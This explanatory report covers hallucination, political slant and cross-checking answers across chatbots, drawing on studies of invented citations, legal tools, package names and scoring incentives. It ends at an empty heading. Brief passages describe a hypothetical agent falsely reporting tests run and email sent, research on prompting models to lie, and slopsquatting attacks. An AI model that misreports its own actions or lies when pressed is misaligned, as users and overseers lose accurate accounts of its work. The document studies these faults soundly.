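# Hallucination and political slant in language models, and checking answers across several systems

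## What are hallucination, political slant and cross-checking?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Many people now use chatbots built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to look up facts and follow the news. A model can produce false statements that read as established fact, which researchers call hallucination. Its answers on contested questions can also lean toward one political side, which is called political slant. Readers may find both faults hard to notice. Cross-checking means putting the same question to several models and comparing the answers, in the hope that a fault in one model's answer will stand out against the others.

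Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent several months of 2026 asking chatbots about claims circulating online. One question concerned a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, identified the clip as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, but described it as footage of a residential building fire, posted by an Israeli news outlet in October 2024. A Gemini model also dated the footage to October 2024.

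Suppose a user had only these three answers. Grok's missile attack and ChatGPT's building fire are different events, so at least one account must be wrong, and the user has good reason to look further. The user cannot conclude that the fire was in Tel Aviv, even though two of the three answers gave that location, because both could have come from the same false caption. Comparing the answers also could not have revealed the right city, because none of them included it.

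OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached ChatGPT through an interface for software developers, which is not how most people use it, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the video files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims on a retest. These objections concern how often ordinary users encounter such errors, and they do not change the limits on what a user can infer from three conflicting answers.

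### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time (a short word or a piece of a longer one). It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks the text against a record of facts. Because of the randomness, the same question can also get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

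The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. The model gets its grammar and most of its factual content from this stage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text and may well follow a question with another question.

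Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Raters, or in some cases another AI model, then compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these judgments to train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict how a rater would score an answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is used only during training, not when a user later asks a question. Its scores reflect what raters liked, which overlaps with accuracy, but a rater who does not know the subject may prefer a wrong answer because it is better written.

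The finished product adds a system prompt, which is text that the maker places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It contains instructions on matters such as tone, when to search the web and how to handle contested topics. The maker can change it quickly without retraining the model, and developers who use the model through a programming interface can write their own. The same model may therefore answer differently in a consumer app and in a test like Full Fact's.

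Many products also search the web. Software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the text that the model is continuing. The model can then use information about events after its training and details too obscure for it to have learned. But the search may return the wrong page, which can lead to a wrong answer. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes a chatbot that was asked for India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The question was based on a BBC Hindi article that gave the figure as 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry page that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

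### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories some patients tell to fill gaps in their memory, without intending to deceive.

The definition includes "unsupported" because of the history of the term "hallucination", which is traced in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Researchers first applied the term to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. In work on summaries, it came to cover any statement that the original document does not support, even a true one. It later came to mean a falsehood about the world as well, and the two senses can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked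 where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Whether the reply is a hallucination depends on whether the task treats the passage or the real world as the authority, and anyone who tests models has to decide that beforehand.

The other half of the definition, "presents as fact", excludes errors that come with a warning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "hallucination" for confident errors, and counts a response as confident if it contains no explicit expression of doubt. By this standard, an incorrect answer of "1987" is a hallucination, but "Possibly 1987, but I am not sure" is not, even if it is wrong, because the reader knows to check it.

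*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating what one believes to be false so that the hearer will accept it as true. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, and the paper uses "belief" only for the answer a model gives when nothing in the request pushes it toward a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose a model gives the correct US poverty rate when asked plainly, but a different rate when a user presses it to write a flattering press statement. By this definition, the model has lied in the press statement. If it gives the same wrong rate both times, it has hallucinated. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws a similar distinction, and its experiments use the system prompt to give the model a motive to lie, for instance by casting it as a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what.

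Researchers disagree about whether confident guesses count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases in which training has pushed a model to sound sure when it is uncertain, which they call incentive errors. Kalai and colleagues treat such guesses as the central case of hallucination. A wrong guess would also meet the formal test that Liu and colleagues propose, which requires only one false claim in the output. Counting guesses as hallucinations also suits users better, because a guess and a mistaken memory look the same to them.

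In a reasoning error, the starting facts are right and a step from them is wrong. Graders for *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of models that operate business software, record these errors separately from hallucinations, such as an invented ID or web address that the model asserts as real. Four models made a reasoning error on a physics problem in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). They invented no facts, but they all set up a count of revolutions in the same way and got 2500, where the answer key had 3536. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), however, counts logical contradictions as hallucinations. A test that grades only final answers cannot distinguish hallucinations from reasoning errors.

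Outdated knowledge is a third problem that people often call hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although the Paris games have since taken place. *HalluLens* does not class this as a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with what the model learned. The remedy is also different, since the model needs newer information, which a web search can supply.

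Real errors can be harder to classify. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had its members ask four assistants news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). When the Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot named Francis, who had died in April. Gemini's answer looks like simple outdated knowledge. Outdated knowledge alone can't explain Copilot's answer, because the same response gave the date of Francis's death.

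A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A model can therefore make fewer errors without learning anything, by abstaining where it would have guessed. In *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide asked three chatbots to define an invented idiom, "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". ChatGPT gave a meaning and said the phrase was popular among young social media users, both of which were hallucinations. Gemini noted that the phrase was not a standard idiom but interpreted it anyway. Anthropic's Claude declined to define it. A single prompt is not enough to rank the three products, but the replies show that models can respond very differently to a question that has no answer.

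### What political slant is

Political slant is a systematic lean in a model's answers toward one side of a political dispute. The literature often uses the word "bias", which also covers social stereotypes, such as those about sex or ethnicity. This report does not cover those stereotypes.

An answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. Asked whether a city should raise its minimum wage, a model may accurately cite only studies that found job losses, or only studies that found higher earnings. It may also cite both kinds but give one three paragraphs and the other half a sentence. Wording can slant an answer too, since "tax relief" and "tax cuts for the rich" may describe the same bill. Declining to answer is often the safest response to a factual question, but it can also contribute to slant. A model may write a campaign speech for one party's candidate and decline the same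 request for the opponent. Neither response need contain anything false, and the slant is visible only when someone compares the two.

Fact-checking each sentence will miss all of this. The EBU's journalists rated answers for accuracy and also asked whether an assistant had added words implying a judgment absent from the cited source, and whether it had given enough context and perspectives for a non-expert to understand the matter. These criteria do not measure political slant directly, but they cover some of the ways it can enter an answer. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment and gave almost no context, and the EBU found that it came across as one-sided.

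A model has a political slant only if its answers lean the same way across many questions. An answer is not slanted just because one party dislikes it. If a question has a well-established factual answer, a model that gives it is accurate, even if some politicians deny it. People on different sides will often disagree about which questions have such an answer.

### Three forms of cross-checking

Cross-checking means asking several separately trained models the same question and comparing their answers. Asking one model the same question many times is not cross-checking, and shows only how consistent its answers are.

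In the simplest form of cross-checking, the user asks each model in a separate conversation, so that no model sees another's answer, and compares the replies. Software can also do the comparing. The method in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) collects one or more answers from each model, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses the groups to estimate how much confidence an answer deserves. For a person reading the replies, disagreement is often the most useful result. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, each with a different university and year. All three titles were wrong. Even a user who didn't know that could see that at most one was right, and look it up in a library catalog. If a question is ambiguous, models may disagree only because they interpreted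 it differently, and the user should rephrase it before looking for an error.

A second form of cross-checking is review, in which the user asks one model to find mistakes in another model's answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes three reviewers, which are the same model in the original conversation, the same model in a new conversation, and a different model. Only the last is cross-checking, because in the other two cases a model reviews its own output. A reviewer can examine the reasoning step by step, which a comparison of final answers does not do. But because it starts from another model's answer, it may accept a claim that it would not have produced itself.

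Models can also discuss a question until they agree, which researchers call multi-agent debate. Each participant answers, reads and criticizes the others' reasoning, and revises its own answer over several rounds. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) notes that in much of this research all the participants are copies of one model. Copies have had the same training, so a debate among them is not cross-checking in the sense defined above. Even when the models come from different companies, their final answers are not independent, because the participants have read one another's answers and some may have adopted another's confidently stated mistake. A user who wants to know how far the models agreed independently can compare their first-round answers.

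In any of these arrangements, the models may share an error from the start because they learned from similar text. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) therefore advises users to check documents or data when these can settle a claim, rather than relying only on the models' assessments of one another.

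## What kinds of false statement do models make?

Some hallucinations contradict facts about the world, and others contradict a document that the user or a search tool supplied. The difference determines where a reader has to look to find the error. If the minutes of a meeting list the next one as Thursday and a model's summary lists it as Tuesday, anyone with the minutes can find the mistake. If a model working without a document gives the wrong year for a minor poet's death, the reader needs an outside source.

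*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into two groups, with 11 types in all. Faithfulness hallucinations are errors relative to a supplied text, and include statements that contradict the text and additions that it does not support. Factuality hallucinations are errors about the world, and include wrong facts about real things, invented things, and invented claims about real people or objects. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, as a pre-trained language model. Some of the 11 types, such as an answer in the wrong format, need not contain anything false, so they fall outside this report's definition of hallucination.

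A model can avoid one kind of error and still make many of the other, because the two tasks require different abilities. To answer from a document, a model has to find the right passage and keep to it, which even a small model may do well. Without a document, the model relies on what it retained from training, and small models retain less. Xu and colleagues saw a similar split in a fairly small model trained to detect hallucinations. It put 83% of test samples in the right category but often passed factual errors as correct, scoring 36 out of 100 for wrongly recalled facts and 27 for confused or misinterpreted ones. The researchers attribute these errors to gaps in the model's background knowledge. They tested only error detection, but a model needs the same knowledge to answer without a source.

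Broad knowledge can also make a model less faithful. Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI legal research tools, that a model may have seen a general legal rule far more often in training than an exception to it. It may then state the general rule even when the document it was given sets out the exception. A faithful answer is still false if the document is wrong or out of date.

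### Invented references

Models asked for scholarly references often cite works that do not exist. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. The fabricated references often attached real authors' names to invented titles. Linardon and colleagues later found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

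Naser asked ten models, most of them small or inexpensive, for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 results against three scholarly databases. Software scored how well each reference's title, authors and year matched a real record. Under a strict threshold, the share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under a looser one, it ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. The looser figures are probably closer to the share of invented works, because a spot check found that 71 of 75 borderline references were genuine. Most of the references that failed the strict test were distorted versions of real papers, and only 6% bore no resemblance to any indexed publication.

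Such references also reach published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match any record for ordinary reasons, such as a misprint or a source that no database covers, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four collections they studied. The method gives a total but does not identify which references a model invented. Most affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones. When the researchers followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched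 references into journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived peer review.

Searching for the exact title in a library catalog or scholarly database exposes most invented references. If the search returns a similar title by the same authors, the model has probably garbled a real work. A reference is also more likely to be real if several models produce it. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more produced. But models tend to agree on famous papers, so keeping only the titles they agree on will also discard real works that are less well known. Agreement also doesn't show whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for.

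### Invented court cases

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is the best-known example of a problem that courts in many countries have since faced. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects rulings on this problem in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

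An ordinary web search can produce a false citation. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, though that count was incomplete. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small. The database cannot be used to measure how often lawyers file invented citations, however, because with a few exceptions it includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out invented citations that judges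 and opponents did not notice.

Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for invented citations. They found no spike in invalid case citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that humans are bad at citation too. Their finding is compatible with Charlotin's count, since a couple of thousand cases would hardly show among millions of filings that already contain many human errors.

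Looking up a citation quickly exposes an invented case. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free tool that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks warns that a match proves only that the case exists.

### Real sources cited for claims they do not make

In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A citation lookup would have passed both versions, so someone had to read the decisions to find the error.

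Magesh and colleagues designed their study to catch errors of this kind. In the first half of 2024 they tested three commercial products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Each product searched a legal database before answering, and the companies had advertised that this avoided hallucinations. The researchers fixed 202 questions in advance, put them to the three products and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without a database, and graded the answers by hand. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise.

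The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. A correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would therefore count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lower hallucination rates, but more than 60% of its answers were refusals or lacked citations.

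These rates describe products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. People still cite the rates as if they were current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 17–33% for such systems.

Reading the cited source is sometimes not enough to tell whether a claim is true. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", which broadly means that a court has no power to waive them. A reader who checked the rules would see that the paragraph doesn't exist. But the claim could still be true on other grounds, and judging that requires expert knowledge, or research by someone who has it, because it depends on how the Supreme Court treated a related deadline in an earlier case.

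### False premises, obscure details and outdated law

While preparing their study, Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Ginsburg had joined the majority. The tool did not correct the premise and explained her supposed dissent with an argument about imported copyrighted works. The opinion lists the justices who joined it, so a user could find the error by looking it up, but an answer that builds on the user's own mistake gives them no reason to check.

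Models also give wrong details about real but obscure people and works. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and the tool's own summary suggested that the author was a Judge Ellis. The decision was hardly notable either, since only one ruling outside the case's own history had cited it. A user can check who wrote the opinion by reading the original document. Other obscure facts, such as the birthday that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times, may have no public record, and a user may have to ask someone who knows.

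Outdated facts can be especially hard to spot when they come with a genuine source. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI which standard courts apply to abortion regulations under the US Constitution, it answered that the standard was "currently" the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* test and which no court had overturned. Under *HalluLens*, a model is not at fault for repeating what it learned before its training ended, but Lexis+ AI could search a legal database.

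Lawyers normally catch outdated law with a citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overturned a case. The citator symbol beside *Reynolds* was positive, so checking only the case the tool cited would have falsely reassured the user, who had to check *Casey* as well. Outside law, the equivalent is to look for a recent source and check its date.

### Invented software packages

A model that writes code may name a package that does not exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can add a package to these registries, so an attacker who finds out which names models tend to invent can register one and fill it with malicious code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

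In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and compared the packages they named with lists from two package registries. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7% did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names among them. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

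The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name reappeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. Asking the same model again would therefore expose some invented names, but the model would repeat many others. The names varied more across models, and 81% came from only one of the models tested.

That last figure counts every name once, however rarely a model used it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models from four companies and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different names in Churilov's data, but they accounted for about 42% of the times a model used an invented name. A programmer who compared several models would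 often see the same invented package more than once. Smaller models still invent far more names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of about 25% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

Running the code normally exposes an invented package, because the installation fails. But if someone has registered the name, the installation succeeds and may run an attacker's code. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, in at least one case with malware. Looking up the name in the registry has the same weakness. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package suggestions from coding models as hallucinated, and about half of those names already existed on PyPI, many as lookalikes of better-known packages. It is safer to copy the package name from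 the official documentation of the software the programmer wants.

### Actions an agent did not take

An agent is a model that can act through other software, for instance by running programs or sending email. Agents can also give false reports of their own work. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a set of tests and email the results to a colleague. The agent writes that all the tests passed and that it sent the email, but it never ran the tests, and the email failed with an error.

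An agent's false report of its own actions is usually a faithfulness hallucination, because the model's context already contains the record of those actions, including any error message. The user can check the report against the log of executed commands, the test output and the sent-mail folder, but an encyclopedia or outside database wouldn't help. A second model that sees only the final report cannot check it, but one that can read the log may notice a missing step.

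## Why do models state falsehoods instead of saying they do not know?

The models could have avoided many of the errors described so far by saying that they did not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

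The *Nature* paper revises *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which the same four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI, released in September 2025. They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern, and that later training fails to remove these errors because the tests developers use to judge models reward guessing.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

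Models repeat some falsehoods because their training text contains them. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training document were true. Under that assumption, a model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents. But pretraining optimizes a model to match the probabilities of the whole range of text, and neither of these models does that.

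The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is telling valid text from errors. Take all the plausible texts that a model might write, of which V are valid and E are errors. Then make up a quiz by flipping a coin for each item. On heads, draw a valid text, with common texts coming up more often than rare ones. On tails, pick one of the E errors at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. It marks a text as valid if that probability is above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

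error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it marks as valid and their true total probability.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the quiz. Each false text has a 1/(2E) chance of coming up in the quiz, but if the model marks it as valid, the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. The model can also mark true texts as errors. If such texts make up 20% of what people write, they make up 10% of the quiz, since half of its items are true. A calibrated model also puts about 20% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. The true ones can take up very little of this, at most 1/E each, so the rest goes to false texts.

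Suppose that the only texts are statements giving the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, ignoring leap years. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays but not the other 200, so for those 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each statement about them has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model marks them all as errors. It is wrong about the 200 that are true, which make up 10% of the quiz. V/E is about 0.3% and δ is zero, so the floor is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it writes about one of those 200 people a fifth of the time and nearly always gets the date wrong.

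The floor is of little use when either correction term is large. V/E is small for birthdays, but a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is larger there. The researchers prove a separate result for multiple choice. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. This reasoning covers base models, but post-training has other goals and may leave a model poorly calibrated.

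### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn from many examples. But one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the training data. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird is of a species not yet in the log is then roughly 20%.

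If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A calibrated base model gives dates for these people too, and almost all of those dates are wrong. The model may remember every birthday that appears once, since these birthdays only indicate how many others are missing. Models from different companies may well lack the same facts, because they learn from similar text.

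The full theorem again has correction terms. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N the number of training examples, and E the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. If s is 20%, δ is zero and there are a billion training examples, the third term is also about 0.5 points and the floor is 18.9%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the floor falls to 7.7%. With ten thousand, the third term is about 90 points, so the theorem gives no floor. The simple rule that the error rate is at least s therefore needs a very large training set. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this floor, so no much higher floor could hold for every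 model.

The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which nothing else in the data helps to predict. It also assumes that users' questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that this second assumption is unrealistic, and expect more errors when it fails. They cite a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination. The theory also fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training.

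The explanation that models make errors on facts seen only once in training works less well for invented references. Scholars publicize their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages, yet models still invent references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. They explain mistakes in counting letters in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

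### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Developers have made progress on this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages abstaining. Most tests report accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Abstaining therefore never has a higher expected score than guessing, even when the guess is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

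The researchers illustrate the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's higher accuracy in the first test did not come from knowing more.

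Nine of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other well-known tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining. It adds that the argument is stronger for multiple choice, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of being right. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

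Developers use test scores to choose among training methods and versions of a model, so they may reject a method that makes a model more cautious because it lowers accuracy. They can also train models directly on test questions. If a model is rewarded only for giving the right number in a math problem, it gets no reward for saying it does not know.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

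p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal.

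If this penalty had applied to the SimpleQA answers above, GPT-5-mini would have scored −46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −210. This would have reversed the two models' order, but both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some school examinations and in AA-Omniscience, a test of models' factual knowledge. Kalai and colleagues also recommend telling the model what the penalty is, and changing the main tests instead of creating more tests for hallucination. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses may each be right for different uses, and developers would have to agree on how bad an error is. A stated penalty lets the same model guess in one case and abstain in another.

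In February 2026 the researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, because it also removed some right answers. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the method raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had reason to reject a method that reduced errors.

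### How models recognize what they know

Research on the internal workings of models suggests that models often carry some information about whether they can answer a question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers found a circuit that is active by default and makes the model respond that it has too little information. When a question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the question concerns an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer.

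The researchers then switched on the features for a known answer, and the model consistently stated that Batkin plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features influence whether the model answers.

The same failure can occur without any interference. The model may recognize a name but have no other information about the person. Recognizing the name still suppresses the default refusal, so the model makes up a plausible answer. This could explain errors about minor public figures, whose names appear in many documents that give no birthday. But Anthropic studied only one model, and cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce artifacts.

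Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten small open models from five developers. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions for which they had removed a necessary document. They compared the scores each model gave, before it wrote anything, to the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

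The gap between these scores was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them to some extent from answerable ones. Yet the models still favored answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. The components that favor answering act in the earlier layers of the network, while those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even when the researchers amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold, the number of wrongly answered questions hardly changed.

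The researchers also trained a small separate program to use these components to determine whether the model should answer. The program was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself. The model therefore contained some of the information needed to abstain but did not use it.

The two studies describe different sequences. In Claude, refusal is the default and a familiar name overrides it, whereas in the open models a tendency to answer builds up first and a weaker correction follows. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions, since one study used unfamiliar names and the other used passages that lacked the answer. Both findings fit the claim that models guess when they could abstain, but neither study tested whether accuracy scoring is the reason.

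### Objections to the theory

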